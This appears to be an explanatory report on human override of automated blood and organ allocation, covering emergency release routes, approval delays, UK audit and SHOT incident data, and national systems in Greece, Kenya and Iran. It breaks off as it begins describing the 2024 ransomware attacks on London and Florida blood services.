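# Human override of automated allocation in emergency blood and organ supply: authority, latency and accountability

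## How scarce blood and organs are allocated, and what an override is

Blood and organ allocation is how health services decide which hospital or patient receives a donated unit of blood or a donated organ when there is not enough for everyone. Software does much of the routine work, such as restocking a hospital's blood refrigerator to a set level or ranking the patients who could receive a particular liver. The rules and the software together make up an allocation system. Most systems apply fixed rules or add up scores, and few use machine learning, in which a program derives rules from past data.

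An override is a human decision that replaces or blocks what the allocation system would have done. Examples include a laboratory manager ordering ten extra units before a bank holiday and a doctor taking blood for a bleeding patient before the usual tests have finished. People override because they have information the software lacks or because the patient cannot wait, but also out of habit, convenience or favouritism. An override must therefore be made by someone with authority, meaning power recognised in law or local policy. Someone must also be accountable for it, which means explaining the decision afterwards and bearing its consequences, and this requires an accurate record of what happened.

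### A unit of blood from donor to patient

A donor gives about half a litre of blood. The blood service tests it for infections, determines its group and separates it into components, mainly red cells (which carry oxygen), platelets (which help blood to clot) and plasma (the liquid part). Hospitals hold stocks of each. When a clinician requests red cells, the hospital's transfusion laboratory tests a sample from the patient, selects a compatible unit and issues it, and staff at the bedside check its label against the patient's identity.

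Before issuing blood, the laboratory may perform a crossmatch, which tests the donor unit against the patient's blood. For many patients it can instead use electronic issue, which replaces the crossmatch with a computer check of the patient's records. The Blood Stocks Management Scheme's *Inventory Management Best Practice Guide* (2024), written for British hospital laboratories, recommends electronic issue where possible, partly for reasons of supply. A unit reserved for one patient is unavailable to others, even if that patient never needs it. The guide advises laboratories to return unused red cells to general stock within 24 hours, and to consider a limit of four to six hours for platelets.

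Compatibility depends first on two blood group systems. In the first, red cells may carry a marker called A, one called B, both, or neither, which gives the groups A, B, AB and O. People normally have antibodies against any A or B marker they lack, and those antibodies can destroy transfused cells within minutes. A group A patient can therefore receive A or O red cells, a group B patient B or O, an AB patient any of the four, and a group O patient only O. For plasma these rules are reversed, because plasma contains the antibodies. The second system is based on a marker called D. A person without it is D negative and usually has no antibody against it at first, but may form one after receiving D positive cells. In a later pregnancy, that antibody can cross the placenta and attack the blood of a D positive fetus.

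Group O D negative red cells lack A, B and D, so doctors can give them to most emergency patients whose blood group is unknown. Fewer than one person in ten in Britain has this group, and it is far rarer in East Asia. These few donors must supply both the patients who can take nothing else and emergency patients of every group. Hospitals add to the strain when they give O units to patients whose own group is known and in stock. To protect the supply, the Blood Stocks Management Scheme advises hospitals to consider O D positive cells in emergencies for men over 18 and for women past childbearing age, which it sets at 50. These patients may still form the antibody to D, but it poses no danger to a future pregnancy.

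Red cells and platelets do not keep long enough for stockpiling to solve shortages. Red cells last 35 days in Britain and up to 42 in the United States, and platelets last only five to seven days. Frozen plasma lasts a year or longer. Laboratories therefore have to balance the risk of running out against the waste of discarding expired blood.

### Refilling a hospital's stock

Hospitals commonly manage this trade-off with an order-up-to level, a target that each order brings the stock back up to. *Optimizing the blood supply chain*, Wemelsfelder's 2025 doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, reports that a single organisation in the Netherlands supplies 113 hospitals with about 400,000 units of red cells a year. It also reports that some orders are for particular scheduled transfusions, but most follow order-up-to levels for each ABO and D group.

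Suppose a hospital uses an average of 12 units of one blood group a day, with a standard deviation of 5, and orders every morning for delivery the next morning. The units on the shelf and on order must last two days, because the next morning's order won't arrive until then. Expected use over two days is 24 units and, if daily demand varies independently, the standard deviation is 5 × √2, or about 7. To keep the risk of running out near 1 per cent, the hospital adds 2.33 standard deviations, about 17 units, and sets the target level at 41. On a morning with 26 units on the shelf and 4 on the way, the software orders 41 − 26 − 4 = 11 units.

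A haemorrhage can make demand jump suddenly, but the calculation assumes that demand varies smoothly around its average. One patient who needs 20 units that afternoon would leave 6 on the shelf, half a normal day's use, and the software would add 20 to the next order whether or not the blood service had them. Staff who know that a difficult operation is coming can raise the order beforehand. Some British laboratories already have a formal opportunity to intervene, because they authorise or cancel the top-up orders that the supplier's software drafts.

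The blood a hospital ordered yesterday also limits what a doctor can do today. In her simulations, Wemelsfelder assumes that a hospital meets same-day requests from its own refrigerator because emergency deliveries are expensive. She tests a more ambitious allocation system, an optimisation model that assigns particular units to particular patients. It first minimises shortages, then weighs several aims against one another, including matching eleven lesser blood group markers more closely, using older units first, and saving widely usable groups such as O D negative. Experts chose the weights, and no part of the model learns from data.

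When three simulated hospitals shared their transfusion schedules with a common distribution centre, shortages fell by 92 per cent and mismatches on the lesser markers fell by about 30 per cent. But mismatches rose for one group, people with autoimmune haemolytic anaemia, a disease in which the body destroys its own red cells. The increase was 46 per cent in the regional hospitals and 13 per cent in the university hospital. These patients' requests arrived only on the day of transfusion, after the model had already matched many of the best units to patients with scheduled transfusions. The patients were simulated, but any system that plans for known demand can leave patients whose requests arrive late with a poorer choice of units.

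### Ranking candidates for one organ

Units of group A red cells are much alike, but hundreds of people may need a donated liver that usually only one can receive. Organ allocation software first removes candidates who cannot use the organ, for example because of blood group or body size. It then ranks the rest by criteria that the network has set in advance, such as medical urgency, waiting time, tissue match, distance from the donor hospital or expected benefit. Some networks sort candidates into classes and rank them within each class, while others give every candidate a points total.

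Staff offer the organ to the transplant team of the first candidate on the list. If that team declines, perhaps because the patient has an infection or the organ looks poor, the offer passes to the next candidate's team. The rules allow for such refusals, so they are not overrides. An override occurs when someone skips a candidate who should have received the offer, a practice that has become a public controversy in the United States. Every refusal takes time, during which the organ deteriorates. In ordinary cold storage, a heart lasts about four hours, a liver around twelve, and a kidney a day or somewhat more.

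Organ overrides are easier to audit than blood overrides, provided that staff record the true reason. When an organ offer skips a patient, that patient can be identified because their name is above the recipient's on the list. An extra order of blood takes units from a common pool, so usually nobody can tell which patient went without.

### How far automation has gone

Blood services have automated record-keeping and reordering much more than the choice between competing claims. Greece is still automating its records. The Zakynthos newspaper Ημέρα reported that, until recently, 22 of the 96 public hospitals with a blood department kept records by hand, and the other 74 used various programs with few connections between them. The health ministry's central system, EPOPTIS ("overseer"), is meant to show national stock in real time and track each unit from collection to transfusion. The ministry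 sped up the project after a patient in Piraeus died in the summer of 2025 from a transfusion of the wrong blood.

On 12 October 2026 the health minister, Adonis Georgiadis, announced the decisions that set up the central system and a national donor register, which To Pontiki's *Ενιαίο Ψηφιακό Σύστημα Αιμοδοσίας* (2026) described as running in a verification phase. A ministry circular of 3 November then made EPOPTIS the compulsory channel for every hospital's requests. A hospital that runs short must state how much it needs and for what purpose. The request lapses after three days unless the National Blood Centre (EKEA) grants it, according to vimatisko.gr's *Αλλάζουν όλα στην αιμοδοσία στα νοσοκομεία* (2026). So EKEA's staff still choose who gets the blood, and only the lapse is automatic in the reported procedure.

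How fully hospitals comply is less certain. Proto Thema's *ΕΣΥ* describes ministry instructions for full operation, but these don't prove that hospitals followed them. According to To Pontiki's *Σε ψηφιακή εποχή η διαχείριση του αίματος μετά το μπάχαλο* (2026), the circular also requires EKEA to report delays and malfunctions as hospitals activate their systems, so the ministry evidently expected some hospitals to have trouble.

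Kenya has no automated system for allocating blood, so there is nothing to override. Staff search for blood themselves while patients wait. The Standard's *Study reveals Kenya's blood shortage crisis goes beyond a lack of donors* describes a study in three counties, drawing on nearly 200 health workers, donors, patients and officials, which found staff spending hours phoning nearby hospitals and arranging transport. By mid-2021 the head of the national transfusion service was expecting complete tracking of blood bags within about six months, according to Business Daily's *Agency bets on tech to lock out cartels from blood banks*. In November 2026 Jeremiah Mumo, a director at the country's Digital Health Agency, told a hackathon that Kenya needed a national system that would show every blood bank's stock in real time and use artificial intelligence to predict shortages by blood group and place.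 Capital FM (2026) reported that any adoption of the winning prototypes would depend on separate reviews and agreements.

Iran comes closest to using machine learning. Its blood transfusion organisation already has software that records each unit from donation to transfusion and the stock in every province, its deputy head told جنیدیمقدم in *پروژه هوش مصنوعی در اولویت پژوهشهای انتقال خون قرار گرفته است*. On 29 September 2026 (the date given in IRIB News' *آغاز طرح پیش بینی نیاز فرآوردههای خونی با هوش مصنوعی*), she announced the start of the organisation's first pilot of AI forecasts of blood demand by region. She said the technology could reduce human error and make better use of resources, but Mehr News reported no results. Tools for distribution are at an earlier stage. Mehr News' *هوش مصنوعی به کمک جذب بانوان و جوانان به چرخه اهدای خون* reports that Lorestan province made a smart system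 for forecasting and distributing stock one of the themes of a programming contest. A forecast can change where a service collects and stores blood, but it does not choose who receives it. For now, an override in a blood service mostly means setting aside a target, a rule or a safety check.

### Four kinds of intervention

Changing the rule affects every later case. A blood service might lower all order-up-to levels during a shortage, or a transplant network might give waiting time more weight. Such changes can look technical but move harm from one group of patients to another. When Wemelsfelder reweighted her model to favour patients for whom a mismatch is most dangerous, their mismatches fell by 65 per cent in the simulated regional hospital and 62 per cent in the university hospital. Among the larger groups, women under 45 and general patients, mismatches rose by 4 and 17 per cent. The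 expected number of patients forming new antibodies rose overall by 11 and 19 per cent. A committee may reasonably accept that trade-off because the consequences differ so much in severity, but it should be accountable for it as a choice about patients.

An override can change one decision without changing the rule, as when a laboratory manager cancels that morning's order or a coordinator offers a kidney to someone lower on the list. The quality of the record matters most here, because a specific person has acted on specific knowledge, and a reviewer can compare what the system proposed with what that person did and ask why.

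An override can also release a unit without a required check, leaving its recipient unchanged. A doctor who calls for red cells before the crossmatch accepts a risk of incompatibility because delay carries a greater risk.

Sometimes staff have to work without the system altogether. Greece experienced this briefly in October 2026, though no attacker was involved. EKEA began installing its new local software on Monday 12 October, and deliveries to hospitals in the Athens region ran late on Tuesday and Wednesday. In Ημέρα's *Εθνικό Κέντρο Αιμοδοσίας* (2026), EKEA attributed the delays to necessary safety checks, said it had covered urgent needs throughout, and gave Thursday as the day for the return to normal. But the hospital doctors' federation said that on that Thursday the Thriasio hospital had postponed planned operations and started them only after 11 a.m., with blood from neighbouring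 hospitals. A federation officer said the hospital's software could not read the barcodes on the blood units.

The minister called the complaint false. Newsbomb's *Τι συμβαίνει με τα αποθέματα αίματος στα νοσοκομεία* (2026) reports that the hospital's management said at midday that operations were going ahead, but did not say whether there had been a problem earlier. Both sides may be right about different hours of the same day. The federation also claimed that the borrowing had left the lending hospital at Nikaia short. If so, the improvised override moved the shortage from one hospital to another, the kind of effect that should be visible to anyone with a national view of stock.

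### The time condition

An override helps a patient only if it is fast enough. Latency is the time from the moment a need arises to the moment the unit reaches the patient, including any time spent on approval. As a condition:

time to notice + time to decide + time to get approval + time to deliver ≤ time the patient has

Suppose a patient will die in 20 minutes without blood. Staff need 3 minutes to recognise the bleeding, 2 to decide on emergency blood and 10 to fetch it, which leaves 5 minutes for approval. If the doctor on call takes 15 minutes to answer the telephone and approve the release, the override fails, even though everyone had the authority to act and used it correctly. The hospital therefore has to approve the exception in advance, as a pre-authorised override, so that staff can use it without asking anyone at the time. Staff still judge whether the patient meets its terms,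 and somebody should review that judgement later.

Advance approval removes only the delay in getting permission. If the nearest suitable unit is an hour away, permission will not save a patient who cannot wait that long, and the remedy is to change where the service keeps its stock. An exception that nobody has to request is also easy to use too often, and emergency red cells come from the scarcest blood group. For less urgent requests there is time to ask questions, and the Blood Stocks Management Scheme recommends that hospital committees agree beforehand what laboratory staff should ask clinicians. A legal duty to keep a human in charge of a system likewise achieves very little if that person cannot act in time.

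Every case therefore raises the questions of who may override, how long it takes, and who answers for the result. According to vimatisko.gr's account of the Greek circular, hospitals may contact one another directly to look for blood in an emergency, provided that they record the transfer in EPOPTIS at once, but only EKEA may order the transfer. The sending hospital answers for prompt dispatch, the receiving hospital must confirm and register the delivery, and staff who fail to record stock or its use commit a breach of duty. The reported rules set no limit on how long EKEA may take to issue the order.

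## Releasing blood to a bleeding patient before the checks are complete

A patient who is bleeding heavily can die while the laboratory is still testing a sample. Hospitals therefore have several ways of releasing red cells, and the faster ones skip checks. Using a faster route overrides the normal release rules. British hospitals usually approve that override in advance through the major haemorrhage protocol, a procedure for getting blood quickly to such a patient.

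### Which check each route leaves out

The blood service has already tested the units, so the release routes differ in how much the laboratory learns about the patient before release. The laboratory normally begins with a group and screen. Staff determine the patient's ABO and D groups, then check for antibodies to many other red cell markers by mixing the patient's plasma with reagent red cells that carry them. People can form these antibodies after a transfusion or a pregnancy.

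For a crossmatch, a biomedical scientist (the laboratory professional who tests and issues blood) then picks a unit of a suitable group, mixes some of its cells with the patient's plasma and looks for a reaction. If there is no reaction, the scientist labels the unit for that patient and releases it. In one case described by Serious Hazards of Transfusion (SHOT), the UK scheme that collects reports of transfusion errors and reactions, laboratory staff expected full crossmatching to take at least 40 minutes.

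Electronic issue replaces that last mixing test with a computer check. The software confirms that the laboratory has established the patient's group, usually from two separate samples, and that neither the antibody screen nor the patient's history shows a significant antibody. It then compares the patient's group with the group in the unit's barcode and allows the scientist to print a label. Once the sample results are in the system, this takes a few minutes. The software uses fixed rules, not machine learning. It can miss an antibody to an uncommon marker that the reagent cells lacked, and it depends on the accuracy of the records it reads. A patient with a known antibody does not qualify and needs a crossmatch. The FDA once required American laboratories to obtain a variance, meaning permission to depart from the rules, before using a computer crossmatch, but it later revised the regulation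 and dropped that requirement.

Electronic issue also works away from the laboratory. In *Inventory Practice Survey Full Report 2025*, Jones, Staples and colleagues (2026) surveyed 184 hospitals and organisations in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and 62 had refrigerators for remote electronic issue at outlying hospitals without a 24-hour laboratory.

If the patient cannot wait for the antibody screen, the laboratory can release group-specific units, which are matched only for the patient's ABO and D groups. If there is no time to group the patient either, staff use emergency group O units, which require no test on the patient. They should still take a sample before the transfusion starts, so that the laboratory can switch to the patient's own group as soon as possible.

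| Route | What the laboratory has established | Check left out |
|---|---|---|
| Crossmatch | Group, antibody screen, and no reaction with this unit | None |
| Electronic issue | Group and a negative antibody screen | Mixing the unit's cells with the patient's plasma |
| Group-specific issue | Group only | Antibody screen and mixing test |
| Emergency group O | Nothing about the patient | Group, antibody screen and mixing test |

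Many hospitals also keep emergency units in satellite refrigerators near the patients. In the survey by Jones and colleagues, 80 of the 184 respondents had one in the operating theatre department, 72 in maternity and 37 in the emergency department. Most of the emergency department and maternity refrigerators held only two O D negative units. These can keep a patient alive while the laboratory prepares more, but someone still has to tell the laboratory that more blood is needed.

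### Who may authorise the emergency route

In Britain the treating team normally starts the emergency route itself, by activating the major haemorrhage protocol. The *2025 Audit of Compliance with Major Haemorrhage Protocols* (National Comparative Audit of Blood Transfusion, 2026) measured hospitals against a standard under which frontline clinical staff should recognise major blood loss early and know when to activate the protocol. All 172 hospitals and organisations that answered its organisational survey had one. The hospital has already accepted the risk of giving blood that hasn't been tested for compatibility with the patient, so the clinician decides only whether this patient qualifies.

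Patients with red cell antibodies are harder to supply because ordinary emergency units may carry the marker that their antibodies attack, and finding units without it can take hours. Hospitals can then use concessionary release, giving the best available match even though it does not meet the usual requirement. In the audit, 110 of the 172 protocols covered concessionary release and 60 did not. If the protocol does not cover it, the clinician has to find someone who can accept the risk at that moment, typically a haematologist (a doctor who specialises in blood).

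In the United States, federal rules leave the decision to a physician and do not make the patient wait for the paperwork. Section 606.151 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (FDA, 2021) first sets out what a laboratory's compatibility testing procedures must include. Staff must positively identify the recipient's sample. If the recipient has been pregnant or had a transfusion in the previous three months, the sample must be less than three days old. The laboratory must also have a way to demonstrate incompatibility between the donor's cells and the recipient's serum or plasma.

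Paragraph (e) of the same section requires procedures to speed up transfusion in life-threatening emergencies. The laboratory must keep a record of every such case, including documentation, signed by a physician, that justifies the emergency action. Under section 606.160, the requesting physician must sign the release record "before or after release", but the section sets no deadline for signing afterwards. A copy of section 606.151 that CustomsMobile checked in February 2026 has the same wording on emergencies.

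A separate provision covers blood that a supplier ships before finishing the required tests on the donor's blood, such as those for infection. The label must say that the blood is for emergency use only and list the tests that haven't been completed. This override carries a different risk, because untested blood could infect a patient even if the blood groups match.

Under the rules, the physician makes the medical judgement. *Labeling and Release of Crossmatched Blood*, an undated US Army training text, describes this as weighing the risk of giving uncrossmatched or partly crossmatched blood against the risk of waiting for the tests. A physician who decides not to wait must tell the laboratory how urgent the case is.

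The laboratory may not act on a doctor's authority. In one British case, an emergency department patient had a haemoglobin level of 39 grams per litre, less than a third of a typical healthy value. A doctor telephoned the laboratory to activate the protocol. The scientist asked whether the team had taken a sample, and the doctor said that it would follow but the patient needed blood immediately. Five minutes later the doctor rang again and got the same question. The patient's heart stopped at 13:58, two emergency units arrived at 14:11, and the heart restarted three minutes later. According to SHOT, the scientist thought that the doctor wanted group-specific cells and was waiting for the sample. The clinical staff apparently did not know that they could collect group O units from the laboratory. The first transfusion came about 25 minutes late, although nobody had refused the request. The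 patient survived the episode but later died of the underlying condition.

### How long the emergency route takes

The audit collected records of 3,792 patients from 186 hospitals, nearly all of them in the United Kingdom, for April to June 2025. It aimed for 40 patients from each hospital. The sample covered patients for whom staff had activated the protocol, together with some who received large amounts of blood without an activation. Hospital staff took the times from recent records. The results table gives these intervals in minutes:

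| Interval | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation to release of red cells | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Release to collection | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Collection to start of transfusion | 5 | 10 | 18 |
| Activation to first unit transfused | 12 | 20 | 35 |
| Activation to patient's own blood type | 11 | 52 | 128 |

The directly measured overall median is 20 minutes. The audit's discussion gives it as 18, which is the sum of the first three medians, but the medians of separate steps do not generally add up to the median of the whole. The discussion also gives the wait for blood of the patient's own type as 41 minutes, while the summary and results table give 52, and the audit does not explain the difference. On the data collection form, this wait ends when the laboratory issues the unit, so the patient received it somewhat later.

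More time passes after a porter or nurse collects the blood than in the laboratory. In another fatal case, staff urgently requested red cells for a newborn baby, and the laboratory authorised and issued a unit within 5 minutes. The person carrying it had to wait at the door of the operating theatres because they had no access. By then staff had moved the baby to the special care unit, but nobody had passed this on. The transfusion began about 25 minutes after the request, although suitable units had been in the theatre refrigerator all along.

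The audit measures time from when the laboratory learns of the activation, so it leaves out the time taken to notice the bleeding and reach the laboratory. Of the 120 respondents whose staff activate the protocol through the hospital emergency number, 63 also required a separate call to the laboratory, which staff sometimes forgot to make. One switchboard took 8 minutes to connect a call. In a case SHOT describes, an anaesthetist with a bleeding patient about to have an emergency caesarean section rang the laboratory's emergency number three times without an answer. The only scientist on duty that night had gone for a break and left the mobile phone behind. It took 10 to 15 minutes to reach anyone, a delay the audit would not count.

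About a third of the patients with usable times waited more than half an hour for their first unit, and 12 per cent waited more than an hour. Some of these waits were probably harmless. Maternity teams often activate the protocol early as a precaution, and 32 per cent of the obstetric patients in the audit needed no red cells at all. Roughly a fifth of the patients who received red cells had no usable time for this interval.

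The audit also found signs of overuse. Some staff activated the protocol for patients without massive bleeding to get blood or a porter sooner. Others took emergency O D negative units from a satellite refrigerator when fully crossmatched blood was ready. The audit gives examples but does not report how often either happened.

### What a minute of delay does to survival

The best-known estimate comes from American trauma centres. Meyer, Vincent and colleagues (2017), in *Every minute counts*, measured the time from activation of a massive transfusion protocol, the American counterpart of the British procedure, to the arrival of the first cooler of blood. Professional guidance in the United States recommended delivery within 15 minutes, with a goal of 10. Each extra minute went with a 5 per cent increase in the odds of death, after the analysis allowed for the proportions of red cells, plasma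 and platelets that patients received. (Odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving.)

The patients came from the randomised trial PROPPR, according to the literature summary from MTQIP, a trauma quality programme in Michigan. But the trial randomised patients to different proportions of blood components, not to fast or slow delivery, so the result on delay is observational. A hospital that is slow to deliver blood may also be slow to get patients to surgery, and the analysis could attribute some deaths caused by late surgery to late blood. It could also understate the harm of delay, because staff may hurry most for the patients most likely to die.

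A later paper, *Every Minute Matters* (2024), gives a higher estimate, with mortality rising by 11 per cent for each minute of delay in transfusion. It examined patients with low blood pressure and penetrating injuries, such as stab and gunshot wounds. Some received blood from ambulance crews and others only after they reached hospital. The ambulance programme added 5 minutes to the journey but brought the first transfusion forward by 19 minutes. The paper rates its own evidence at level IV, a low grade.

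Both figures are based on the assumption that every minute of delay does the same harm. Results for military casualties in the review *Pre‐hospital transfusion of red blood cells. Part 2* give reason to doubt this. Among casualties who received blood within 15 minutes of rescue, 3 per cent died within 24 hours, compared with 21 per cent of those whose treatment was delayed. The review reports no visible benefit after adjustment for transfusions at 16 to 20 minutes, but that group included only about 30 casualties, too few to rule out a sizeable benefit or harm. It seems safe to conclude that delay kills some patients with severe injuries. The exact harm done by one minute of delay is much less certain, particularly outside trauma, which accounted for only 12 per cent of the patients in the British audit.

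### What one more approval call costs

If a hospital required a haematologist to approve every emergency release, the approval call could delay transfusion. The audit's median time from activation to first transfusion is 20 minutes, and in one audited case a hospital extension took 7 minutes to answer. If the approval call also took 7 minutes, and the scientist waited for approval before preparing any blood, the first transfusion would start after 27 minutes. A patient who needed blood within 25 minutes of activation would receive it too late because of the call.

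The hospital can reduce this cost by changing the order of the steps. The median time to release is 4 minutes. If someone else makes the call while the scientist prepares the units, the blood is ready at 4 minutes and the approval arrives at 7, so the patient waits 3 extra minutes. If the paperwork can follow the release, as the American signature can, the patient waits no longer at all. When the call and the preparation start together and the release needs both, the rule is:

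extra delay = approval time − preparation time, or zero if preparation takes longer

Meyer and colleagues' estimate of a 5 per cent increase in the odds of death per minute of delay can be used to calculate roughly how much a 7-minute delay matters. Over 7 minutes, the increase compounds to 1.05⁷, or about 1.41. For patients with a 20 per cent risk of death, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.35, which is a risk of 26 per cent, or about 60 more deaths per thousand patients. Even if the delay causes only a tenth of that association, the approval call would have to prevent about 6 deaths per thousand, by stopping dangerous releases, to offset the harm from the delay. That is a lot to expect when most patients have no antibody for a haematologist to worry about, though the case for asking is stronger for the few who do.

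### Three delays

The *Delayed Transfusions* chapter of SHOT's annual report for 2025, by McCullagh, Bolton-Maggs and Rosa, records 308 delayed transfusions. Fifteen patients died, and SHOT judged six of these deaths probably related to the delay and nine possibly related. Another 11 patients suffered serious harm. Communication problems were the most common main reason for delay, with 90 reports, followed by departures from procedure (53) and errors with blood samples (52).

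Technical faults with computer equipment were the main reason for delay in only 22 reports, but they accounted for a larger share of emergency delays (8 of 51) than of delays to routine transfusions (6 of 118). Hospitals reported 42 delays during major haemorrhage, down from 73 the year before, and 8 patients in those 42 cases died.

SHOT's *Avoidable, Delayed and Under or Overtransfusion (ADU) Case Studies* (2026) describes an incident from the past decade in which staff had the authority to take emergency blood but could not open the refrigerator. A woman arrived at an emergency department with a suspected ruptured ectopic pregnancy, in which a pregnancy outside the womb causes internal bleeding. Staff repeatedly tried and failed to take O D negative units from the department's refrigerator, and they had similar trouble at the refrigerators in theatre and maternity. Someone activated the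 major haemorrhage protocol, but the wrong alert went out, which delayed the response further. The woman had lost 3 litres of blood by the time she received a transfusion in theatre, and she needed intensive care.

Investigators found that an upgrade to the electronic blood management system had prevented staff from removing units. A single software fault could lock all three refrigerators, so they were not independent sources of blood. In the national audit, about three quarters of the respondents with remote refrigerators controlled them electronically. A mechanical way to open the door, with a record made afterwards, would have preserved the override that the hospital had already approved.

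In the second case, a woman was bleeding massively around the time of childbirth, and the laboratory found a new red cell antibody in her sample. Laboratory staff told her clinical team that a haematology registrar, a doctor training as a specialist, had to approve the release of any emergency group O or group-specific cells. This requirement, rather than the software, delayed her blood, though SHOT does not say by how long.

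The registrar's opinion was useful, since some of those units might have provoked a reaction. But the antibody had been in the patient's blood before anyone found it, and until then the protocol would have let her receive group O cells without a specialist's approval. Once the laboratory found the antibody, it knew more about her risk but could no longer use the fastest way of getting blood to her. A protocol that covers concessionary release avoids this delay by letting the laboratory send the best available units at once while the registrar advises on what to do next.

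Staff may also fail to act on an approval. In another of the scheme's cases, a haematology consultant advised immediate transfusion of emergency group O red cells, with steroids, for an elderly woman whose blood tests were unreadable. Staff gave the steroid at 03:13 but no red cells, and her heart stopped two hours later. She later died, and the scheme considered her death possibly related to the delay.

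The third delay began with a new laboratory computer system. In SHOT's chapter on information technology, Rowley, Rahimi and Davies describe a patient who bled during emergency bowel surgery while laboratory staff repeatedly failed to issue red cells electronically. In a longer SHOT account, apparently of the same operation, theatre staff telephoned for two crossmatched units at 12:37, and a scientist began work. An hour later no blood had come, so theatre staff rang again. The laboratory started the second request on a different sample because its system did not show that a crossmatch was already under way.

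When theatre staff rang again at 13:42, a member of the laboratory staff, unaware that units from the first request were waiting, told them that crossmatched blood would take at least 40 minutes. Theatre staff asked for group-specific blood instead. Staff could not issue the units because the newer sample had invalidated the older one in the system, they were scanning the wrong barcode, and the error message did not make clear which sample to use.

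Theatre staff activated the major haemorrhage protocol at 13:55, after the ordinary route had run for 78 minutes without delivering anything. Three minutes later a porter collected emergency units, the crossmatched units and plasma. The patient's haemoglobin had fallen from 107 to 40 grams per litre, and the patient had a cardiac arrest but survived. The team could have used the emergency route much earlier. The callers had not said how urgent the request was, although they had mentioned a blood loss of 2.5 litres. The hospital had introduced the software two months before, and this was its first major haemorrhage since. The tests before launch had not covered a case of this kind.

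### Harm from ignored and missing warnings

Many software warnings prevent serious mistakes, so these delays do not mean that software should never stop anyone from taking blood. Rowley and colleagues reviewed 889 reports from 2025 that involved information technology, including some where better software could have prevented the error. Of these, 151 concerned flags, alerts and warnings. In 55 cases staff did not heed a warning, in 33 a flag was out of date, inaccurate or disabled by mistake, and in 63 nobody used a flag or rule that the software had available. The chapter attributes no deaths to information technology errors, but it lists 15 cases in which they may have contributed to serious harm.

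Only the 55 unheeded warnings could count as overrides, and the totals do not separate scientists who deliberately dismissed a message from those who never took it in. SHOT attributes 38 of the 55 to laboratory errors. One possible cause is alert fatigue, in which people who see many unimportant alerts stop paying attention to the important ones. In the chapter's example, a patient with a suspected bleed in the upper gut needed a second unit of red cells but no longer had a working drip. Ward staff sent repeated electronic requests to the night team, which was short of staff and deleted them as old or duplicate tasks because someone had already put in a drip earlier that day. These alerts were messages between colleagues, not safety warnings from a laboratory system, so the case is better evidence of the effects of repetition and workload than of scientists ignoring compatibility messages.

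A missing warning can also do lasting harm. A woman of childbearing age with O D negative blood needed an emergency transfusion in theatre. The laboratory had rejected her earlier sample for labelling errors, and for two days her clinical team did not notice that she had no valid result. She received O D positive cells by mistake and formed antibodies that could endanger a future pregnancy. The laboratory had one qualified scientist on duty instead of three, staff were trying to conserve O D negative blood during a national shortage, and they did not use the colour-coded emergency units. The computer system gave no alert about the D group during emergency issue, when staff had the least time to think and an alert might have caught the error.

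Unclear alerts can also contribute to transfusion errors. In 2022 a woman received two units of blood after a caesarean section, and one unit carried the K marker. She formed an antibody to K, which can harm a fetus. Her next baby was born unaffected, but she decided against further pregnancies because of the risk. The causes SHOT cites include an inexperienced scientist, possible fatigue, and the unclear wording and function of the system's alerts. The hospital's remedies included a new system with better warnings and better procedures for overriding them.

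Even correctly chosen emergency blood can be dangerous when staff can't see the patient's transfusion history. One hospital in the national audit had upgraded its laboratory system the day before a haemorrhage, and past transfusion records were unavailable for several days. The patient reacted to emergency O D negative cells, probably because of an old antibody to the Jk(a) marker. If staff had been able to see the record, they could at least have weighed the known risk of a reaction against the danger of the bleeding.

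Release software should handle these harms differently. There is good reason to block a unit whose ABO group is incompatible with the patient's, because the transfusion could kill within minutes. A D or K mismatch can seriously affect a young woman's later pregnancies, but she has to survive the haemorrhage first. For these mismatches, a warning that staff can read and override in a few seconds makes more sense than a locked door or a compulsory telephone call.

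### Why incident reports give no rate

There were 55 reports of unheeded warnings in the year, but nobody knows how many other warnings staff dismissed correctly, because a scientist who rightly dismisses an irrelevant message has no incident to report. If staff dismissed 1,000 warnings in total, 55 bad outcomes would be an alarming 5.5 per cent, but if they dismissed a million, the rate would be about one in 18,000.

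The delay figures have the same problem. McCullagh and colleagues list just one near miss in 2025, against 308 delays. Near misses must be far more common than that, so staff evidently don't report most of them. Reports of delay rose from 95 in 2017 to 308 in 2025, but McCullagh and colleagues say that growing awareness has brought more delays to light. Rowley and colleagues similarly attribute part of the increase in technology reports to wider use of computer systems and better recognition of their role. A rising count could therefore mean worse care, better reporting or both.

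The reports describe both good and bad overrides, but usually as details of some other failure. One night, when a hospital's transfusion laboratory had no staff, a clinical team that knew how to reach the emergency blood units took them for a woman with a suspected ectopic pregnancy, and she recovered fully. At another hospital, the protocol required the first pack for a bleeding surgical patient to include cryoprecipitate, a plasma concentrate that helps blood to clot. A scientist who had seen frozen components go to waste on an earlier shift decided not to thaw any. The cryoprecipitate came 75 minutes late, though the patient survived. The scientist had a real reason to avoid waste, but the protocol already gave priority to the patient's need.

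Unlike SHOT, the national audit counted how often staff used the emergency route, recording 3,640 activations in its sample. But it did not assess how clinicians managed individual patients, so it cannot show how many activations helped, made no difference or did harm. Dividing the deaths recorded by SHOT by the audit's activations would not give a meaningful rate either, because the two sources cover different periods, hospitals and kinds of case.

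A real estimate would need a record of every emergency release and every dismissed warning, with the reason and the outcome, including the many cases in which nothing went wrong. Some hospitals' records fall far short of this. One hospital told the auditors that its electronic tracking system did not follow emergency units unless staff had issued them to a named patient, so the hospital relied on a paper form. Of the 172 organisations in the survey, 39 did not audit their major haemorrhage protocol, and another 44 audited it once a year or less.

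## Two cyberattacks that forced blood services to work by hand

Overriding an automated system in exceptional cases assumes that the system still handles the rest. Criminals disabled such systems twice in the summer of 2024 with ransomware, malicious software that blocks an organisation's access to its own data until it pays. The first attack hit Synnovis, which runs laboratories for several London hospitals, and the second hit OneBlood, a blood service in the south-eastern United States. Both regions still had blood, but staff in London could no longer match units to patients quickly enough, and staff in Florida could not label units quickly enough to send them out.

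### London: blood that hospitals could not match

SYNLAB, a diagnostics company, owns Synnovis jointly with two National Health Service (NHS) trusts, Guy's and St Thomas', and King's College Hospital. The attack came on Monday 3 June 2024, and that afternoon Guy's and St Thomas' warned its staff that it had lost access to the transfusion software and that only urgent blood components would be available, according to Insurance Journal's *London Hospitals Hit by Cyberattack Affecting Blood Transfusions* (2024).

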